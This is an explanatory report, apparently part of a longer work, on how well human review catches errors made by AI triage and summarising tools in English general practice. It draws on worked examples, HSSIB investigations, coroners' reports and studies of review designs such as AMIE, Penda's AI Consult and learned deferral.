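The catch rate in the Swedish eardrum experiment was 25%, so the second row is plausible. The third row is the easiest to overlook, because a practice could truthfully say that a clinician reviews every case the software flags as urgent, even though that clinician would never see any of the 20.

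Now add a second reviewer. Call the two catch rates c1 and c2, and assume that the reviews are independent, so that a miss by the first reviewer tells us nothing about whether the second will miss the same patient. Then:

patients still missed = missed cases × (1 − c1) × (1 − c2)

Two reviewers who each catch 50% of errors would leave 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 patients with an uncaught error, and a third would leave 2.5. If this calculation were right, a health service could make the risk as small as it liked by adding reviewers.

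### Why the second reviewer catches fewer

The formula makes the system look better than it is because it treats all 20 patients as equally hard to spot. Some urgent patients describe typical symptoms, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm, and most reviewers would notice them. Others are harder to spot because their heart attack feels like tiredness and nausea.

Suppose 10 of the 20 are typical, with a catch rate of 90%, and 10 are atypical, with a catch rate of 10%. The average is still 50%. The first reviewer catches nine typical patients and one atypical one, which leaves 10 as before, but nine of them are atypical. An equally good second reviewer catches an average of only 1.8 of those 10, which leaves 8.2 patients instead of 5. The second reviewer is just as skilled and careful, but has a catch rate of only 18% because the first reviewer has already caught most of the typical cases.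 A third reviewer would leave 7.3.

The general version of the formula has an extra term:

share missed by both = (1 − average c1) × (1 − average c2) + covariance of c1 and c2

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers' catch rates rise and fall together across patients. Here both reviewers are 0.4 above their average for typical patients and 0.4 below it for atypical ones, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The share missed by both is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and 41% of 20 is 8.2. Even this assumes the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. If the screen shows that the first reviewer chose "routine", the second may also anchor on that decision.

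The extra term can also be negative. Suppose the second reviewer catches 90% of the atypical patients, whom the first finds hard, but only 10% of the typical ones. Then only 1.8 of the 20 remain. A GP who can examine the patient and ask about the family comes closer to this than a colleague who rereads the same form. The benefit of a further review therefore depends mostly on whether the reviewer has different information or skills.

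English practices received 6.1 million clinical requests online in July 2026. If the illustrative rates applied to all of them, the gap between 5 and 8.2 would amount to nearly 2,000 patients a month.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI and family doctors make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Separate accuracy figures can't reveal this overlap. If software misses 20 of 200 urgent patients and doctors working alone also miss 20, the two groups could be the same people or have nobody in common. The paper proposes an audit in which the clinician and the model judge the same cases, to count how often both are wrong. The audit has no results yet, and it works only where someone can establish the right answer for each case. According to the paper, current reporting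 standards for clinical AI don't appear to require researchers to publish the overlap.

### When several links use AI

One patient's path may soon include AI triage, an AI summary of the record, an AI-drafted letter and AI sorting at the hospital. These tools may not catch each other's mistakes, because evidence from outside medicine suggests that language models are often wrong about the same things.

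*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

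*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A more accurate second tool might therefore make fewer mistakes but still be poor at catching the first tool's.

These results come from exam questions and forecasts, and some of the models are old, so the figures don't carry over to triage. But they are a good reason not to multiply the error rates of two AI tools together. A hospital that buys referral sorting from one company while its local practices buy triage from another may not know whether both products run on the same model.

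Tools can also share an error when one reads what another wrote, as when an invented "no family history" passes from a drafted letter into later records. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a real case involving AI used to summarise documents rather than for triage. A healthy London man in his mid-twenties had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP record instead had an entry, attributed to a tool called Annie, that described chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

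According to an NHS representative, a staff member had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The man was then invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. The next day a nurse taking his blood questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the summary.

The NHS representative called this a one-off human error. That fairly describes the wrong click, but the click could do harm only because the tool had produced a false history. The case also shows that a catch rate can overstate how many errors are kept out of the record. The reviewer noticed this error, which an experiment would have counted as a catch, but it went into the record anyway.

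Patients are an important check on such records. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned in August 2026 that AI tools that transcribe consultations were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, an omission that a patient who remembers the conversation may spot.

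A software fault can affect far more patients than an inattentive receptionist at one practice, because a wrong rule affects everyone to whom it applies. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites two examples from outside AI triage, a fault in the breast screening system that affected 122,000 women and an error in QRisk2, a heart disease risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people. *Coroner raises concerns about ambulance triage of drug overdose* (Bone, 2026) reports a similar worry, raised by a coroner in October 2026, about the algorithm that emergency call handlers use. The coroner wants it to take account of how much of a drug a person has swallowed as well as which drug. Even a conscientious call handler who follows such a rule exactly will repeat its omission on every call to which it applies.

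### False alarms reach a reviewer, but missed cases may not

The worked example has so far ignored over-triage. How much of it there is depends on the software's specificity, which for urgency ratings is:

specificity = non-urgent cases rated non-urgent ÷ all non-urgent cases

Of the 10,000 patients, 9,800 are not urgent. At 85% specificity, the software correctly rates 8,330 of them as routine and wrongly flags the other 1,470. It also flags 180 urgent patients, so only about one flag in nine is correct.

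A practice might choose to review only the flagged requests because there are far fewer of them. At two minutes per request, reviewing the 1,650 flagged requests takes 55 hours, while reviewing the 8,350 routine ones takes 278 hours. A reviewer who catches 50% of the urgent cases would find 10 urgent patients in the routine pile, spending nearly 28 hours on each one found.

A patient with a false alarm gets a call or an appointment, and the clinician soon realises that the problem can wait. But an under-triaged patient may never reach a clinician. Suppose 8 of the 20 under-triaged patients follow self-help advice and drop out before anyone at the practice reads their request. A reviewer who catches half of the errors they see would catch six of the other 12. That leaves 14 of the 20 errors uncaught, though the practice could still report a catch rate of 50%.

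The false diabetes diagnosis shows the same asymmetry. It was caught because it triggered a letter. If the summary had deleted a real diabetes diagnosis, the man would have received no letter, and the nurse would have had nothing to question.

Clinicians tend to regard over-triage as the safer mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, judged errors that researchers had planted in AI answers to health questions. Most thought over-triage was unlikely to harm a patient, even if it was unnecessary. That view is reasonable for the individual patient, but at ten minutes each, the 1,470 false alarms would take 245 hours of appointments, and the urgent patients whom the software put in the routine queue would wait even longer.

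Staff also learn about false alarms much sooner than missed cases. A GP recognises a false alarm within minutes, but hears of a missed case only if the patient comes back or the hospital writes. Most complaints to the supplier will therefore probably be about false alarms. If the supplier responds by raising the cut-off for an urgent rating, the software will miss more urgent patients, and nobody may notice for some time.

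### When the correction comes late

A catch rate counts an error as caught however late someone corrects it. Suppose that in the worked example the first review is on the day of the request and the second is at a routine appointment two weeks later. On the more realistic assumption about atypical cases, the practice finds 10 of the 20 patients on the same day and another 1.8 two weeks later. That delay makes no difference for some conditions, but for a heart attack or sepsis the second review may come too late.

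HSSIB's *Interim report* (2026) on electronic referrals describes such delays between GPs and specialists, though it doesn't attribute any of these cases to AI. One GP suspected skin cancer and referred the patient several times, but each time the specialist service replied with advice based on a photograph. When a specialist saw the patient more than six months later, the diagnosis was melanoma, and the cancer was more advanced than when the GP first suspected it. The GP's assessment was right, and a later link overruled it. The worked example leaves out this risk, which exists wherever a reviewer can change an earlier decision.

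Another GP asked for advice about a man with epilepsy who was having repeated seizures. After a month without an answer, the GP sent an urgent referral, which went unanswered for more than six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died. In a third case, a urology service decided to see a patient with blood in the urine, but someone accidentally cancelled the referral and no one told the patient or the GP. Six months later, doctors found cancer of the womb lining, which needed major surgery.

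Clinicians also told HSSIB that most requests for advice had helped patients, often by getting them a specialist's opinion sooner. GPs sent over 8.5 million such requests between 2023 and 2025, and few incidents were formally reported. Because staff don't report every incident, the investigators could not work out how likely harm was. They recommended an evaluation before the system expanded further. In its reply of 26 October 2026, which HSSIB has published, the government promised one, with interim findings in December 2026 and a final report in summer 2027. The deadline for hospitals to introduce the single point of access had passed before the government replied.

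### HSSIB's investigation of online forms

HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (July 2024) is the fullest English inquiry into the first links in the chain. The investigators searched the national database of serious incidents for 2021 to 2023, searched coroners' reports, and held four focus groups with 35 patients. They also spoke to staff from 16 practices or groups of practices, seven regional health boards and five software developers. These methods are good for finding out how things go wrong, but they can't measure how often requests lead to harm.

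The database held 50,870 serious incidents for those three years. Only 469 (0.9%) came from general practice, although most contacts between patients and the NHS take place there. Of the 469, the investigators found 18 that involved remote care of any kind, including phone calls. They also found seven coroners' reports that raised concerns about remote care. But patients and staff readily described cases in which online forms had caused harm or nearly done so, and staff admitted they hadn't always reported them.

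#### What the forms fail to collect

Patients given an empty text box may leave out something the GP needs because nothing prompts them for it. Forms with set questions collect more detail but tend to follow one symptom at a time. GPs told HSSIB that these forms work for simple problems but make it hard to connect several symptoms in a complicated one. A short list of possible answers can also lead a patient to the wrong set of questions.

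Either kind can miss what a patient is too embarrassed to write, or signs that someone else is influencing the answers. Some patients couldn't use the forms because of language, literacy, disability or the cost of a phone. Several patients believed the form had replaced phone calls and visits, and some had not sought care they needed. Reviewers couldn't have caught those cases because there was no request to review.

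There is no easy fix for the missing details. NHS England research found that the number of questions affected how usable patients found a form more than any other factor, while staff wanted more specific questions for particular symptoms. HSSIB found little guidance on which design is safest.

Errors also occurred after the patient had sent the request. Where the form didn't connect to the practice's record system, administrators copied requests across by hand, and the investigators saw several in the wrong patient's notes.

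Several of the tools used AI to give triage advice. Staff had a mixed understanding of what it did and how accurate it was, but the report doesn't link any particular case of harm to the AI.

#### The delayed skin cancer diagnosis

The skin cancer case in which two reviews failed comes from this investigation, and HSSIB does not mention AI in its account of the case. The patient first went to the practice in person, worried about a skin problem, but staff sent them away to fill in the form. The patient had had skin cancer before, but only the first request included this. The GP's non-urgent referral was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected at that point.

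The practice already had that history when the second request arrived, so a reviewer who saw both requests together could have connected it with the worsening symptoms. Instead, staff relied on the earlier referral and marked the second request as routine. The first decision affected the second, making this a real case of the correlation in the worked example. By the time a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, the patient needed complex surgery.

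HSSIB met the local investigator but did not investigate the case itself. The investigator blamed a combination of the form's questions, the way the software displayed earlier contacts and medical history, and the way the practice had fitted the tool into its other work. The practice had been using the form to cope with a staff shortage.

#### The recommendations and NHS England's response

HSSIB formally recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools and make sure that regional health boards support practices when they introduce the tools. It also suggested that national bodies help practices report incidents, give them enough resources to introduce the tools properly, protect care for long-term conditions, and help developers involve patients and staff in design.

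NHS England first responded publicly by calling incidents "extremely rare", Pulse reported. The care minister Stephen Kinnock told Parliament in October 2024 that they were "very rare" (Parallel Parliament, *General Practitioners*, 2024). Some researchers have reached the same view about remote primary care in general. They may all be right, but the number of reported incidents is weak evidence for this view, because HSSIB had just found that practices under-report them.

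HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety* includes NHS England's formal response. NHS England recognised that an evaluation could be important but said it was "not funded to undertake" one directly. It planned to explore ways of getting one done by autumn 2025. It also promised to update its digital safety standards by autumn 2026, improve training and review products already in use. It had re-examined how it approved one online tool and judged the process robust by its current procedures. This gives some reassurance about the approval process but doesn't show how many patients the tools have harmed.

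### What coroners have found

In England and Wales, coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. If the evidence suggests that others could die in the same way, the coroner must send a report to whoever could prevent it, who then has 56 days to reply. These reports describe individual failures in unusual detail, but they cover only deaths and leave out errors that someone caught in time. They also take a long time, so a report on a death caused by AI triage in late 2026 might well not appear until 2027 or 2028. A lack of such reports today is therefore poor evidence that the tools are safe.

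The death most similar to the case of the invented man on the stairs involved no known AI. *Martin Ormond* (Wilson, 2026), a Lancashire coroner's report, describes a man of 65 who went to his GP practice in January 2025 because he feared he had a chest infection. A nurse practitioner recorded his heart tracing and sent it to an outside company for interpretation. The company sent back a report, and nine minutes later a second one that advised sending him to the emergency department.

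The GP had seen the tracing but could not recall seeing either report. He referred Ormond to a heart specialist, with an expected wait of about two weeks. Ormond died of a heart attack two days later. An ambulance crew had visited that afternoon and also underestimated how urgent his tracing was.

The company's second review produced the right advice in writing, but the advice did not reach the person making the decision. Wilson concluded that the practice seemed to have no effective process for getting such reports to the GP.

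Each handover is a chance to lose a fact like this. If every handover had a 90% chance of passing on a crucial detail, again an invented figure, the detail would survive four of them only 66% of the time. Other reports describe similar losses:

- Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Mark Simpson* concerns a man with repeated chest pain. His practice received the record of an earlier consultation, but nobody passed it to a clinician or added it to his notes.
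- Pulse's *Coroner highlights systemic GP record sharing error after patient death* reports that an out-of-hours GP service could not see a patient's history of surgery and wrongly diagnosed gastroenteritis.
- HSSIB's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* documents the same problem in the other direction, with patients who came to harm because poor communication at discharge from hospital meant that nobody carried out critical follow-up.

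#### The three-day wait

The best-known death after an unanswered electronic request involved an email, not AI or an online form. Mutch (2024), in *Allan Hamilton*, reports that Hamilton emailed his practice in Greater Manchester on 14 November 2023 to say that he was having breathing difficulties and wanted advice. On 17 November the practice replied to ask whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later someone found him unresponsive at home. He had died of pneumonia. Mutch, the coroner, concluded that Hamilton would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he emailed.

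According to Mutch, the practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear way to triage them. No clinician saw his message for three days, so the problem was not a clinician's misjudgment. Even a perfect catch rate at the next review point would not have helped.

The Pike Practice's *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024) disputes part of this, arguing that the practice never encouraged patients to email about medical problems, had separate triage systems for calls and online forms, and sent an automatic reply to every email. The practice accepts that staff read the message 24 hours after its 48-hour standard had passed. The automatic reply that Hamilton would have received promised an answer within 48 hours and directed patients to the online form for appointments, but did not mention emergencies. The practice has since rewritten the reply to tell people with shortness of breath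 or chest pain to call 999, and now audits its response times every month.

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC, 2024) replied to the coroner that having many ways to contact a practice gives patients more chances to "slip through the cracks". It added that NHS England's guidance on handling all requests through a single process doesn't cover email in detail because practices are responsible for their own systems.

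Patients still send urgent messages by the wrong route. Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn* describes an October 2025 survey of 431 GPs and practice managers, which found that 67% were worried about safety now that practices had to keep their forms open all day. Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey, but there are also specific examples. A Norfolk practice received a form for non-urgent problems from a man who wrote that he couldn't breathe, while another 70 forms were waiting. Another patient there used a change-of-address form to report vomiting blood all weekend.

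Software that scans each message on arrival could shorten such waits. Murray Ellender, a GP who co-founded the online form eConsult, commented under Pulse's article that the form already checks free text for words about suicide and self-harm, and would soon check for hundreds of other potentially urgent phrases. Ellender has a commercial interest in the idea. It could have helped in Hamilton's case, where a message about breathing difficulties went unread for three days, but only if the practice's email had gone through the same software.

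## Designing human review that reduces risk

As the worked example of 10,000 requests showed, how a practice checks the software's ratings affects how many urgent patients stay in the routine queue. Because clinician time is limited, the practice has to choose which requests a person reads, whether that person sees the software's rating first, and how to protect the patients whose requests nobody reads.

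### Six designs compared

The staff time given below comes from the same example, in which the software flags 1,650 requests as urgent and rates 8,350 as routine, 20 of them wrongly. Each review takes two minutes.

| Design | What goes in | Who decides | Cost | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | All requests, with the software's rating | The reviewer | 333 hours | Urgent patients whom the reviewer also takes for routine |
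| Review of flagged cases only | Requests rated urgent | The reviewer for flagged cases, the software for the rest | 55 hours | All 20 missed patients, plus any correct flag the reviewer removes |
| Random sample of routine cases (5%) | About 420 requests rated routine | The reviewer for the sample, the software for the rest | 14 hours | Nearly all of the 20, though the practice learns roughly how many there are |
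| Clinician judges first | All requests, with the rating hidden until the clinician has chosen one | The clinician | 333 hours, plus time to compare the two ratings | Patients whom both misjudge, and good advice that the clinician rejects |
| AI checks the clinician afterwards | The clinician's notes and plan | The clinician, after seeing any alert | Little for the software, more for reading alerts | Facts missing from the notes, and alerts that the clinician ignores |
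| Fixed red-flag rules | The patient's answers | The rule, until a clinician lifts it | False alarms | Dangers that the patient describes in words the rule doesn't cover |

A practice can combine these designs, since they miss different errors. Fixed rules, for instance, can run before any of the others because they take no clinician time until a patient's answer triggers one.

### Review of every case: the AMIE studies

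Reviewing every case gives each urgent patient a chance of being noticed, but a reviewer can approve a case without improving it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or personal advice. A separate AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. At any time after the chat, a doctor can read both alongside the full transcript, edit them, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

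Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each once with the AI, once with a doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice, which they weren't used to doing. The overseeing doctors didn't know who had done the interview. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed, compared with 40% for the doctors and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overseeing the AI took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

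The overseeing doctors approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing and judged that the edits had improved them in only 4 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some of this disagreement may reflect different ideas of what a good note contains, and the overseeing doctors reliably corrected details the AI had invented. Still, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the scripted one in only 49 scenarios, so at least a few of the 56 approved messages must have been based on a wrong diagnosis. The next steps in those messages could still have been safe, but an approval rate of 93% doesn't measure how well the doctors checked. In interviews, the overseeing doctors said that reviewing and editing the notes took considerable effort.

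In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adult patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with the patient. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk, but never had to. With 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about three in 100. The supervising doctors stepped in three times without stopping the chat, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date.

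Live supervision takes a lot of doctors' time, because a doctor sits through the whole chat and the patient still needs an appointment afterwards. The next check, in which the clinician reads AMIE's summary or the transcript before the appointment, was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 returned surveys, clinicians reported having had no chance to read either. The study had no comparison group. It also shows little about whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, because clinic staff had already screened emergencies out. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, that could supply a comparison. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

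### Flagged cases and random samples

Reviewing only the flagged cases spares clinicians many appointments for false alarms, but they won't find the patients the software missed. The reviewer can also remove a correct flag. If that happened to 5% of the 180 urgent patients the software flagged, nine more urgent patients would join the 20 missed ones already in the routine queue. A practice can limit this by requiring the reviewer to speak to a patient before lowering the urgency.

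A random sample of routine cases protects few patients directly. A 5% sample would contain one of the 20 urgent patients on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. Its purpose is to estimate how many patients the software is missing:

estimated missed patients = urgent patients found ÷ (share sampled × catch rate)

Finding one urgent patient in a 5% sample suggests that there are 20 in the whole pile if the reviewer catches every error, but 40 if the reviewer catches half. Reviewers therefore need more time than usual and should not see the software's rating, and ideally they should phone the patient. One practice's sample will usually be too small for a reliable estimate, but practices that use the same product could pool theirs.

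### When a review is worth its cost

Deferral means that the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. A practice could defer all routine cases, none of them, or only those above some level of risk. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Send a case to a clinician when:

p × c × L > R

Here p is the chance that the case is urgent, c is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the harm of a miss and R is the burden of a review. L and R must be in the same unit. If R is 1, an L of 500 means that the harm of missing one urgent patient equals the burden of 500 reviews, or nearly 17 hours of work at two minutes each.

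Dividing both sides by c × L gives the lowest p at which a review is worthwhile:

- with a catch rate of 50%, p must exceed 1 ÷ (0.5 × 500) = 0.4%
- with a catch rate of 20%, p must exceed 1 ÷ (0.2 × 500) = 1%

Review by a weaker reviewer is worth less, so a larger share of cases must be urgent to justify it. In the worked example, 20 of the 8,350 routine cases (0.24%) are urgent. That is below the threshold for either reviewer, so at these values reading the whole pile would not be worth the time. At the lower of the two sensitivities reported for PATCHS, about 1.2% of the routine pile would be urgent, enough to justify reading all of it even with the weaker reviewer. At the higher sensitivity, about 0.5% would be urgent, and reading it all would be worth the time only with the better reviewer.

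A practice can review only the riskier routine cases. Suppose the software can pick out a group of 1,000 from the 8,350 routine cases, and that group contains 12 of the 20 urgent patients. A reviewer who catches half the urgent cases would find six of them in 33 hours. Reading the other 7,350 cases would take another 245 hours and find four more. Reviewing only the riskier group would catch six of the ten patients a full review would find, in about an eighth of the time.

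The answer depends heavily on L. If missing one urgent patient is as bad as spending the time needed for 1,000 reviews, even the whole pile in the worked example is worth reading at a 50% catch rate. Those reviews would take about 33 hours of a clinician's time, and many people would consider an untreated heart attack much worse than that. L reflects a judgement about what patients' safety is worth, so clinicians and patients should choose it openly instead of leaving it to a supplier's settings.

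The formula's main weakness is that p usually comes from the same software whose mistakes the review is meant to catch. If the man on the stairs writes that he is "probably unfit", the software may give him a p of 0.1%, and the rule won't send his request to the reviewer. Random samples and red-flag rules are useful because they don't depend on that estimate.

### Software that learns when to defer

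Researchers have tried to learn the deferral rule from data, mostly with medical images. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to such a rule in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. For one condition, fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, this cut the share of cases sent to a human expert from 69% to 36% with no loss on a standard accuracy score.

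The best-known system is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a way to decide, case by case, whether to rely on an AI's reading of an image or a clinician's. It learns from past cases which of the AI's confidence scores have been trustworthy. On a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical, because the system reprocessed old cases and didn't affect anyone's care. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar, later system that grades liver scarring and reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

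Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, point out that work on learned deferral usually simulates the human readers. They used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, and the usual method did worse than earlier work might suggest:

| Who reads the X-ray | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the AI's output | 92.3% |
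| Learned choice between AI and radiologist | 92.0% |
| Learned choice that can also show or hide the AI's output | 97.5% |

The last system sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. Its advantage came from a third option, since the AI's advice helped radiologists with some findings but not others. Choosing among the options based only on which finding was in question was enough to reach the 97.5%. A triage tool might likewise show its rating for problems where it helps reviewers and hide it where it misleads them. The evidence is preliminary, though, because Sun and colleagues combined the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary average reader. They repeated the test on two larger collections of X-rays, but had to simulate how the AI's advice would affect the reader.

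Software can also defer by waiting for more information. *DoC* (2026) describes a system that follows an emergency medical conversation and determines when it has enough information to name a diagnosis. In a test on 60 cases, the system was right 70% of the time after 30% of the dialogue, compared with 62% for a clinician who read the same transcripts. By the end of the dialogue, the clinician was right 90% of the time and the system 80%. The comparison included only one clinician, but it suggests that software could give an early warning while a person makes the final decision.

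All these systems need past cases with a known right answer in order to learn when to defer. Family practice seldom has such cases, because nobody investigates most of the patients the software rates as routine. Staff labels are a poor substitute because the software would learn the staff's mistakes, as with PATCHS.

### Judging before seeing the label

If a label biases the reviewer, hiding it until they have chosen an urgency may help. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, also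 found that judging first protected people against bad advice, though this is only indirect evidence about clinicians.

Forming their own judgment first also makes people slower to accept good advice. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who had listed possible diagnoses before consulting an AI said they tended to anchor on their own list.

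*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis after giving their own answers with doctors who had the AI from the start. In this randomised trial, 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources, and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. That overall difference was not statistically significant, but the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient.

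These results conflict less with the case for judging first than they seem to. The AI in this trial scored about as well as the doctors who used it, and its answers contained no planted errors, so deferring to it usually helped. Judging first helps mainly when the AI is wrong. Even then it offers limited protection, since participants in the Swedish eardrum experiment judged first and still gave up many of their right answers.

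Having reviewers judge requests before they see the software's rating has another drawback in a triage queue. Nearly all "routine" ratings are correct, and a reviewer who can't see them will raise the urgency of some patients needlessly. If that happened to 5% of the 8,330 patients whom the software correctly rated as routine, the practice would need more than 400 extra urgent appointments. And if the software sorts the inbox by urgency, reviewers can infer a request's rating from its position even when the label is hidden. A practice could reserve blind review for the random sample and the cases just below the cut-off, and present those in random order.

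### AI that checks the clinician: the Penda studies

Another option is to show the software's advice only after the clinician has made a decision. The largest test of this approach was at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model at set moments, such as when the officer finishes entering a diagnosis. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can choose to open, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

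Michigan Public (2026) reported a case in which this seems to have worked. A clinical officer named Njeri, prompted by the tool, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and Njeri said the child would otherwise have just gone home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had allocated the tool at random among the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The drop in diagnostic errors amounts to roughly one avoided for every 18 visits. At follow-up, about 4% of patients in each group said they weren't feeling better, with no significant difference between the groups.

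OpenAI made the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know which visits had involved AI, but they judged only what the clinician had written. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could therefore improve the ratings without changing the care.

A randomised follow-up by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

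The notes again improved, and the experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. This may not have changed outcomes because many of the illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, or because the clinics were already fairly good. The tool didn't appear to cause serious harm, but such harm is rare in family practice, and detecting a modest difference in it would take more than 100,000 patients. The language model costs about four US cents per patient, so the tool doesn't need a large benefit to be worthwhile, though that price excludes training, maintenance and the clinician's attention.

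An AI that reads the clinician's conclusion may also lose its independence. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, yet its analysis still showed signs of anchoring on them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tested eight models on difficult published cases, found that a doctor's reasoning could improve the AI's advice or make it worse. Developers could have the software assess the patient's own words in a separate step before it receives the clinician's view. If a receptionist has summarised the man on the stairs as "unfit, wants advice on exercise", a checker that reads only that summary has little information with which to detect a mistake.

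This design also can't help a patient who never reaches a clinician, so it can only supplement a check on the routine pile.

### Fixed red-flag rules

A red-flag rule sends a request to a clinician whenever the patient gives certain answers, whatever the model's score. The rule might cover chest pain, trouble breathing or thoughts of suicide, and only a person can override it. In the ChatGPT Health test, the crisis helpline banner disappeared when researchers added normal blood results. A fixed rule triggered by the mention of taking pills would have kept the banner in place.

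Before Penda used language models, it built decision trees with simple rules for common conditions into its record system. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from about 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the rise can't all be credited to the rules. The rules also covered only a narrow range of problems and left large gaps in history-taking and diagnosis.

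A rule about chest pain could also miss the man on the stairs, unless a language model extended it to words such as "tight". To keep the rule's protection, the developers should let the model add cases to the red-flag group but never remove them. This would cause more false alarms, which accumulate across rules. If a tool had 20 rules that each fired wrongly on 1% of requests, independently of one another, about 18% of requests would trigger at least one false alarm.

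### Explanations, confidence displays and forced prompts

Many proposals keep the same order of review and try to improve what the reviewer sees. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend that triage software give short explanations, show how uncertain its assessment is, and display an "override required" prompt in high-risk borderline cases.

The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect explanations in general to help much. Explanations are most likely to help when they name a fact that the reviewer can check. For example, "Routine: no chest pain reported", shown next to the patient's words "a bit tight on the stairs", lets the reviewer see the mistake, whereas "Routine: low overall risk" only repeats the rating. Explanations also take time to read, and the doctors who oversaw AMIE often shortened its notes by deleting the reasons it gave for its diagnoses. A useful trial would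 plant errors in the ratings and measure whether explanations help reviewers catch more of them in the time they actually have.

Clinicians often ask for a display of confidence, and those interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* wanted the AI to indicate when its answers were uncertain. But the confidence a chatbot states can be nearly useless, as the test with psychiatric emergencies showed. Liu and colleagues describe patients to whom a model gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. Showing "98% confident" in such a case would discourage the reviewer from checking it. A probability derived from past outcomes is more useful for choosing which cases a person should read. Before anyone relies on it, the supplier should check that about one in 100 patients given a 1% risk turns out to be urgent.

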